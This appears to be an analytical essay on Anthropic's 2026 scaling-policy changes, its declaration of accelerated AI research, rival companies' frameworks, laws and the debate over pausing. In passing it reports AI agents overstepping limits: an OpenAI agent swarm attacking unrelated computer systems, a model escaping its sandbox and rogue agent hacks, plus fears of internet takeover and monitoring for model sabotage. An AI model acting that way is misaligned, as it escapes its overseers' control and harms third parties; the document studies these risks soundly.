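In Anthropic's example of the doubling, more computing power makes training three times as effective in a normal year and better algorithms triple that again, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of roughly 81-fold. The pace must be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be double the pace Anthropic would expect without that help. Automation must plausibly explain much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

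The July revision can change whether the threshold is met. Suppose yearly gains would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep them at ninefold. A ninefold gain then takes one year instead of two, so AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened. This doesn't count under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of a runaway process in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement, and a steady pace is not a sign of one.

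That is a fair reason, and Anthropic described the April change as a clarification. But version 3.0 removed the lower threshold just as it was becoming hard to show that Anthropic's models hadn't reached it, and versions 3.1 and 3.4 each excluded an interpretation that would have made the remaining threshold easier to meet. The current text is strict in one respect, because Anthropic meets the threshold if it "observes or expects" the doubling, even before the data confirm it. Anthropic also meets the threshold if its models could replace its whole research staff at no more than five times the cost.

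Anthropic's first Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

In the public version of its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. It was less confident of this than before, according to Webull, because its models now did so well on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

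METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers concerned, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That alone would not meet the threshold, because more staff or computing power could account for part of the speedup.

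### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic used the prospectus for its planned public share sale to announce that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared the three versions of the relevant passage. In October 2026 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, filed with the American securities regulator on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

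The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which the company said that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is consistent with the other statement, which is about where the research is heading rather than about a single model. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

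Basing the decision on a forecast was sensible. A benchmark can't show that progress has sped up until the research behind the speedup is finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark will act late. But Anthropic made the forecast about its own project, so outsiders need evidence they can check. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

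METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could not fill the gap. It says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This may be true, and it would even be a safety reason, but the redactions mean that the public has to take the forecast on trust.

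The policy did not require a halt. According to Anthropic, once the company has met the threshold it will:

1. complete substantial research projects aimed at protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers in the world;
2. record all critical work on AI development in one place, and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or by AI systems;
3. examine the behaviour of its models systematically, partly by studying their internal workings;
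4. become better at finding jailbreaks in its own safeguards than all the outsiders it rewards for reporting them;
5. publish Risk Reports on all this, which at least one independent expert must review.

These are serious measures, and the second would help detect a model sabotaging the company's research. But the policy sets no date for completing them and does not require research to slow down until then. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

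It is also unclear whether Anthropic's promises to delay now apply. They cover models that Anthropic has or "will imminently develop", and a forecast about unnamed future models might not include an imminent one. Even if it does, Anthropic would have to delay only if it was clearly ahead of everyone, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards it had yet to match.

The terms of outside review have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither. For its November reviews, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers could then at least tell how much of the evidence was hidden, which states often can't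 do when they review nuclear disarmament.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund wrote their assessment in March 2026, before any of this happened. At first they disliked version 3.0, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly signal that the company thought the danger was real, and might have moved governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release would get much less attention than a pause.

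They came to see the change more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the promise and use its exception, which would tempt it to claim that it was adding very little risk; or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow. They had doubted all along that it would pause. They also pointed out that Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its future ones.

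Anthropic changed the starting point of its policy. Under the old policy, it began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did less. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if its rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what the rivals are doing, the strong safeguards therefore stay in place under the old policy, and the weaker ones under the new.

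Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged candour, because a company has a strong reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would trigger a pause. The events of November fit this argument, since Anthropic declared it had met a threshold once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. One case can't show that it would have stayed silent under the old rules. American nuclear regulators faced the same temptation. In both cases the better remedy is to give the decision to somebody else, but Anthropic kept the decision and made declaring a threshold crossed less disruptive to its work.

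Other criticisms from Williams and Freund remain. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it could have promised a minimum budget or staff for the goals in its Roadmap. Some people trust its new commitments less because it gave up the old one. Other companies may copy the retreat without also publishing Risk Reports. And if the problem is that no company can stop alone, they argue, Anthropic should be pressing harder for laws that would bind them all.

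### Seoul, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Companies had already tried to solve that problem by making a joint promise. Sixteen of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

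The Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds and judge whether it has crossed them. It looks stricter than any of the companies' own frameworks because it has no exception for careless rivals, but a company could define intolerable risk by counting only what it adds to the risk from others, and so keep its promise while the total danger rose. The commitments are also voluntary, and no outside body can enforce them.

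The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, distinguishes High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, from Critical capability, which could open new ones. Models with High capability need sufficient safeguards before release, and models with Critical capability also need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

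OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. This last condition keeps OpenAI from matching the lowest standard, but if each company need only be slightly safer than the least safe one, that company's standard still roughly determines everyone else's.

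Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" for misuse can go on general release only after a company governance body approves the case for its safety. The third version, in September 2025, extended such reviews to some large-scale internal uses, where a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous before any customer sees it. In the February version, Google describes the safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt something similar. This exception is broader than OpenAI's because it does not require Google to confirm any particular release by a rival or to stay ahead of that rival.

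| Framework | Trigger | Required response | Judge | Grounds for continuing | How amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | Model reaches a capability threshold | Stronger safeguards, or a pause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A rival passes the threshold without equivalent safeguards | By the Board, after consulting the Trust |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | The same, or expected acceleration of AI research | Company's own plans; delay only in two situations | The same, with Board and Trust if marginal risk is important | No clear lead, and not all rivals have strong safeguards | By the Board, after consulting the Trust |
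| Seoul commitments (2024) | Risk reaches a level the company calls intolerable | Safeguards; in the extreme, no development or deployment | Each company | None stated | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before release, and for Critical during development | Company leaders, with internal advice | A rival releases a comparable system with weaker safeguards | By the company |
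| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Model reaches a critical capability level | Safeguards and internal approval before general release | Internal governance bodies | Others do not adopt similar protocols | By the company |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy and the policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allow a company to do less because others do less. A company that cites a rival's weak safeguards may in turn be cited by a third company. None of the exceptions has an expiry date, so a company that has lowered a safeguard because of a competitor has no stated deadline to restore it once the competitor improves.

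### What the law requires

Some of these promises now have a legal counterpart. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act are beginning to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so violating the Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily break the law.

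The California law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law makes it harder for a company to ignore a promise in its framework, but it doesn't set the thresholds or require a halt when a model crosses one.

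The European code comes closer to a stopping condition. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to proceed with a model only if it judges the most serious risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce them, by withholding the model if necessary. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a convenient way to show compliance with mandatory duties under the AI Act. The developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk but has to show them to a European regulator, which can ask questions that the company's board might avoid.

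Under the Californian law, a developer can still change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that finds a threshold too burdensome can therefore lower its own requirements, explain why, and remain within the law.

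## Whether continuing frontier AI development is still defensible

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its policy did not require it to stop, but following that policy does not by itself make continuing right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for continuing at a slower pace. Some of his critics want an immediate pause, and others oppose any slowdown.

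### Amodei's case for careful development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The chance that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, or escape its developers' control, depends on how they train, test and guard it. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

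Amodei also thinks a careful company can make its rivals more careful, through what he calls a "race to the top". The company publishes its safety methods so others can adopt them. Its good practices attract researchers, and the companies that lose those researchers have a reason to improve. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

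Other developers wrote their safety frameworks after Anthropic, which gives this argument some support. But several of those frameworks let a company relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, so competition can spread bad practices too.

Amodei concedes that although a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His case for the strategy depends on the total risk being lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so he and his critics have to argue from how other companies have responded to it.

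In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had models worth studying, and two developments had convinced him that they needed more time. Progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). A swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

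Even so, Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. These are mainly reasons why a halt would be undesirable. As for feasibility, OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently paused some training. OpenAI did so after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Amodei may mean that nobody can make every developer in the world stop for long. That may be true, but it doesn't show that one company or country can't stop.

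### "We would stop"

After stating his belief that people can build AI safely, Amodei adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This exit condition is strong in one respect, because it makes no exception for careless rivals, unlike the promises to delay in Anthropic's formal policy. Leaving out that exception is reasonable, since if nobody can make AI safe, there is little point in building it before China does.

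The condition is much weaker in what would trigger it, because Anthropic would have to conclude that building AI safely is impossible. If the company concluded that the task was possible but that nobody would finish it in time at the present pace, it could carry on without breaking its word. Similarly, a road authority that promised to close a weak bridge if it decided that nobody could repair bridges could keep the bridge open through any number of failed repairs.

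This gap matters in practice because all of Evan Hubinger's colleagues at Anthropic could share his view of the risks without triggering Amodei's condition. Hubinger, a research lead, works on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as its developers intend. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he considers today's models low risk but said the company was not clearly on track to solve alignment. He was worried about future models that improve themselves repeatedly.

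The belief in question is presumably that of the company's leaders. They have spent years arguing that careful development works and have just sold shares to the public on that basis, so they have personal and financial reasons not to change their minds. Amodei doesn't name any evidence that would persuade them to. He took the attacks by OpenAI's agents as a reason to slow down, which leaves open how much worse an incident would have to be for him to see it as a reason to stop.

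In the September essay, Amodei proposes checking some of the facts through embedded evaluators, outside experts who have roughly the same access to a company as its employees. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their findings could help other people judge whether Anthropic is on track. But he doesn't ask them to decide whether safe development is possible, and their role in his account doesn't include halting anything.

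A more useful condition would depend on whether the company is on track. Anthropic could promise, for example, to stop training more capable models if most of its embedded evaluators did not expect its safety methods to work on the next generation by a stated date. Its leaders might object to the date or the choice of evaluators, but they could then propose others.

### A six-week delay and a two-week wait

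Anthropic has taken several voluntary steps. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and it postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary.

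Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety and security work, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would set this wait at 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend it.

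Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of these measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026):

| Measure | Median estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
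| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months for AI that fully automates AI research; about 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 5 to 7 per cent of that time, because other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has not paused its smaller-scale research, which he expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". They may not disagree much, since Amodei seems to be talking about the next AI model and Lifland about the capabilities that matter most.

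Six weeks of security work could still be valuable even if dangerous models arrive almost on schedule, because a model is harder to steal once its developer has better defences. The value of the delay therefore depends on what Anthropic achieves before it starts training in January. If it published the security standard it was aiming for, outsiders could tell in January whether it had succeeded.

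The waiting period does more because it would apply to each model that might help build the next. The estimates for it assume that developers keep up the 14-day wait as progress accelerates, and that a 60- to 90-day wait covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, and most of the benefit would disappear if it dropped the wait after one model.

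Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, one person asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be moving its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that such a deception would be egregious and that an employee would expose it. The chance of a leak offers some protection, but embedded evaluators would offer more, because they could compare the company's computing schedule before and after the announcement.

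### The case for pausing now

Lifland supports much of what Amodei proposes, including compulsory risk assessments, embedded evaluators and a government power to block dangerous models. But he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks a pause would provide time and show China that the Americans were serious, and they could then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In his view, they should resume only if negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, they should go as slowly as they could without losing, and try to slow China down too.

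Amodei and Lifland both want an agreement with China, but Amodei would have companies continue more slowly while governments negotiate, and Lifland would have them stop. Under Lifland's plan, anyone who wants to resume has to show that the talks have failed. His plan puts more pressure on the American side to negotiate, because American companies would lose money every week until they had an agreement or proof that they couldn't get one.

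Lifland's condition for resuming development needs a date and someone to decide whether it has been met, just as Amodei's condition for stopping does. Chinese developers are behind, so their government might gain from long, friendly and fruitless talks while its companies caught up. An American president who disliked the pause could instead declare the talks a failure after a month.

Lifland also prefers to set the pace by capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He thinks that waiting for each developer to prove its next model safe is the wrong approach at present. I think a cap has a clear advantage because inspectors could measure computing power, while experts will argue about whether a model is safe enough. However, a cap would also limit useful safety research unless the rules exempted it, and an exemption would give companies a reason to describe ordinary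 research as safety work.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to more than the pace of AI development. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she argues that it is evil to try to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, unless scientists agree that it is safe and the public has consented. Her view resembles a conditional permission in which neither condition has ever been met. More safety research at Anthropic would not help meet the consent condition, because the company's staff can't consent on behalf of everyone else. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down, but under his plan companies keep building during that debate.

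### Whether Anthropic's standard is high enough

The race to the top can make AI safe only if the leading developer's practices are good enough. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that they are. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei assumes that excellent management and moderate caution will also be enough for superintelligence. If Anthropic's best practice is "still woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, copying it won't make a rival safe.

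A road authority can prevent many accidents by inspecting every bolt and training its engineers well, but that won't save a bridge if nobody yet knows how to build one across a river that wide. Amodei would answer that researchers are learning how to make AI safe, and that they are learning a great deal from current models. Mowshowitz can reply that Anthropic is moving on to the next model before they have finished learning.

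Mowshowitz also complains that the company is racing to superintelligence so that it can race to the top, which encourages its rivals to do both. Amodei explicitly denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that a leading company speeds up the field, which supports most of Mowshowitz's complaint.

Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. This could weaken his case for staying at the frontier, because it suggests that Anthropic could slow down and keep part of its influence. Yet after the White House announced an accord on superintelligence, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, included the remark in a list of criticisms,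 and that Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that its employees know how serious the risks are but are "locked in a race" to build powerful AI before rivals they expect to be less responsible (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's essays may describe the strategy he intends, while Coxon may be describing the one many employees think they are carrying out.

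### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first", and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They concluded that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. Frank (2026) reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the following evening.

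The signatories disagree about what should happen next. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that they include both AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the statement, said they disagree about almost everything but all fear what a company may do once it decides "its own dominance is the greater good". The statement is therefore evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic, not of support for a pause. Jeff McMahan also signed it, but the text doesn't compare AI with deterrence or war.

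Some signatories have individually gone further. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too, according to the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A common objection to a unilateral halt is that it would merely clear the way for rivals. His demand would avoid that objection only if legislators acted before the rivals caught up.

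The charge about pledges is true, since Anthropic did drop its promise to pause. The word "quietly" is less fair, because the company announced the February rewrite and gave its reasons. The evidence on lobbying is mixed. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic refused to back an earlier California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions. Amodei has said the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53, the law California eventually passed. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different bills.

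In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed other choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters on biological information, a delay to the release of its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. The choices are good evidence that the company cares about safety, but they don't show that what it is building is safe enough to build.

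Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, which Amodei called ordinary business. They are ordinary for a company that plans to continue, but each one makes stopping more expensive, which is a problem for a company that says it would stop if it changed its mind. It would help if Anthropic negotiated the right to cancel or resell the computing power after a safety halt.

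### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

Some of the anger at Anthropic is about what its employees said rather than what it built. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the old Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company as firmly as the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. Mowshowitz quotes this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, along with an older LessWrong exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the policy's commitment to pause, and called such criticism lazy.

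After Anthropic dropped the commitment, Hubinger explained he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that the company would never move them. His words can be read that way. But people don't usually call something a commitment if they can drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient, and Habryka had good reason to think he was hearing a promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic but did not work there when it made the commitments, defends the change on different grounds. He argues that companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely, so they will sometimes commit to the wrong thing. This is a good argument against making such promises, but it is less helpful to a company that has already made one and benefited from it.

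On Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic did benefit from its promise to pause. Many people who worried about AI accepted continued development as a compromise, partly because the company had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Some of them made career decisions because of Anthropic's assurances. When the company withdrew the promise, it didn't ask those people whether they still accepted the work.

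Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka does want the company to stop and campaign for a general pause, but for reasons unrelated to its old policy. He calls that policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people who break promises should answer for it. On this view, because Anthropic failed to keep its word, it owes an honest account of what it told people and should not expect them to trust its next assurance as readily.

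Mowshowitz gave Anthropic a way to win back some of that trust. He wrote that he would publicly say he had been wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. Six weeks without pretraining, while other research continues, seems too short to meet that condition, though it is more than he expected in the spring.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

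In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that OpenAI, too, was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

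Altman said these limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as human abilities grew. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thought this was a fancy way of saying there were no limits. He has a point, because if people become more capable by using AI, each better model could raise the limit for the next one. Such limits restrain a company only if someone else decides when to raise them.

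Altman and Brockman's promise is, on its face, stricter than Amodei's. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes them as writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Under Amodei's condition, Anthropic stops if it decides that safe AI is impossible. OpenAI would have to stop if its own way of building AI gave up control, even if a safer way existed. But OpenAI hasn't named anyone outside the company to judge whether that has happened.

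If both companies mean what they say, each would slow down if the other did, and the remaining difficulty is arranging it. Amodei points out that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. The developers also have to agree on what to limit. Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that he would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one. These obstacles are serious, but a government could remove the legal one and set a common rule if the companies couldn't agree.

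### People who reject a slowdown

Some people who accept that AI is dangerous still think slowing down would be a mistake. In the debate that Mowshowitz quotes, the researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, argued that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have been small steps towards an international agreement. By 2026 he no longer thought that plausible, and he concluded that racing gave most people now alive the best chance of a good outcome.

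The argument is strongest if Chinese developers would use the time to take the lead and would be less careful once ahead. In that case, an American slowdown would move the danger elsewhere and give the United States less control over it. A supporter can also say that Amodei partly agrees, since he too insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on the export of advanced chips, and has enough of an advantage to take some precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with him about this. Since the spring, the American government has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This falls well short of an agreement to slow down, but it is evidence that some cooperation is possible.

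Other opponents of a slowdown think that its supporters overstate the danger. If they are right, every month of delay loses lives that AI could have saved. Amodei knows what such a delay can mean, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose that AI would save a million lives a year, that a slowdown would postpone this by one year, and that the feared catastrophe would kill all eight billion of us. The slowdown would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. If AI would save ten million lives a year, the slowdown would have to cut the chance by more than one in 800.

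So a sceptic can't rely on the benefits of AI alone, and must also believe either that the danger is extremely small or that a slowdown would hardly reduce it. The second belief is easier to defend, particularly about a slowdown by one company.

People can also doubt the talk of catastrophe and still want limits on AI companies. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thinks Anthropic has always paid too much attention to possible future disasters and too little to the harm its models can do now. Criminals have already used Claude to commit fraud and steal Mexican government data. Pausing pretraining for six weeks would not help the victims, because existing models would stay on sale.

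### Disagreements about facts and about promises

The case against a unilateral halt depends partly on how much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended the company with a hypothetical in which AI development has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds quickly and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. In that case, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

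The example leaves out the possibility that a halt would persuade others to slow down. Call the probability of that p, and suppose that a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent. If Anthropic stopped permanently, the chance would be 0.95p + 0.6(1 − p), which is more than 0.8 only if p is above 57 per cent, and few people would put p that high. But if Anthropic could resume when nobody followed, and the lost time lowered the chance only from 80 to 77 per cent, a pause would be worth trying if p were above 17 per cent.

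The size of the gap between companies matters just as much. If a rival's chance of doing things well were 75 per cent instead of 60, even a permanent halt would be justified once p was above 25 per cent. Anthropic's employees naturally tend to think well of their own company, so outsiders should estimate this gap. Embedded evaluators could do so if they worked at several companies.

A developer's lead limits how long it can pause without being overtaken. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In September he thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. By his figures, the Americans need more time than their lead gives them, so they would have to lengthen it with export controls or reach an agreement with China. The 60- to 90-day wait he wants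 in law would provide only two to five months, on Lifland's estimates.

People who disagree about how hard alignment is will also disagree about how much time would be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, more than any lead over China could provide. If he is right, an international agreement is necessary, and Amodei's measures are useful mainly as practice and for gaining a few months to negotiate one. If Amodei is right, a moderate slowdown by a few American companies could achieve most of what a pause would. Evidence could narrow this disagreement, for example if alignment methods that worked on one generation of models kept failing on the next. But researchers may not get clear evidence until they have built dangerous models.

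Better evidence on all these points would not settle whether Anthropic broke a promise. If a halt in 2026 would have achieved nothing, Anthropic would have been right not to halt, but people who had supported the company because they expected it to halt would still have a complaint. In the debate that Mowshowitz describes, one observer noticed that critics of the new policy tended to talk about duties and broken promises, while its defenders tended to talk about consequences. Habryka replied that both were right.

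The promise does affect what outsiders should believe, because they have to rely on Anthropic for much of what they know about its models, its safeguards and its reasons for continuing. Someone who trusted the company in 2023 and felt misled in 2026 has less reason to accept its word that it would stop. Anthropic could need less trust from outsiders if it gave up some control, for instance by letting its embedded evaluators postpone any training run by 60 days and publish their objections during the delay.
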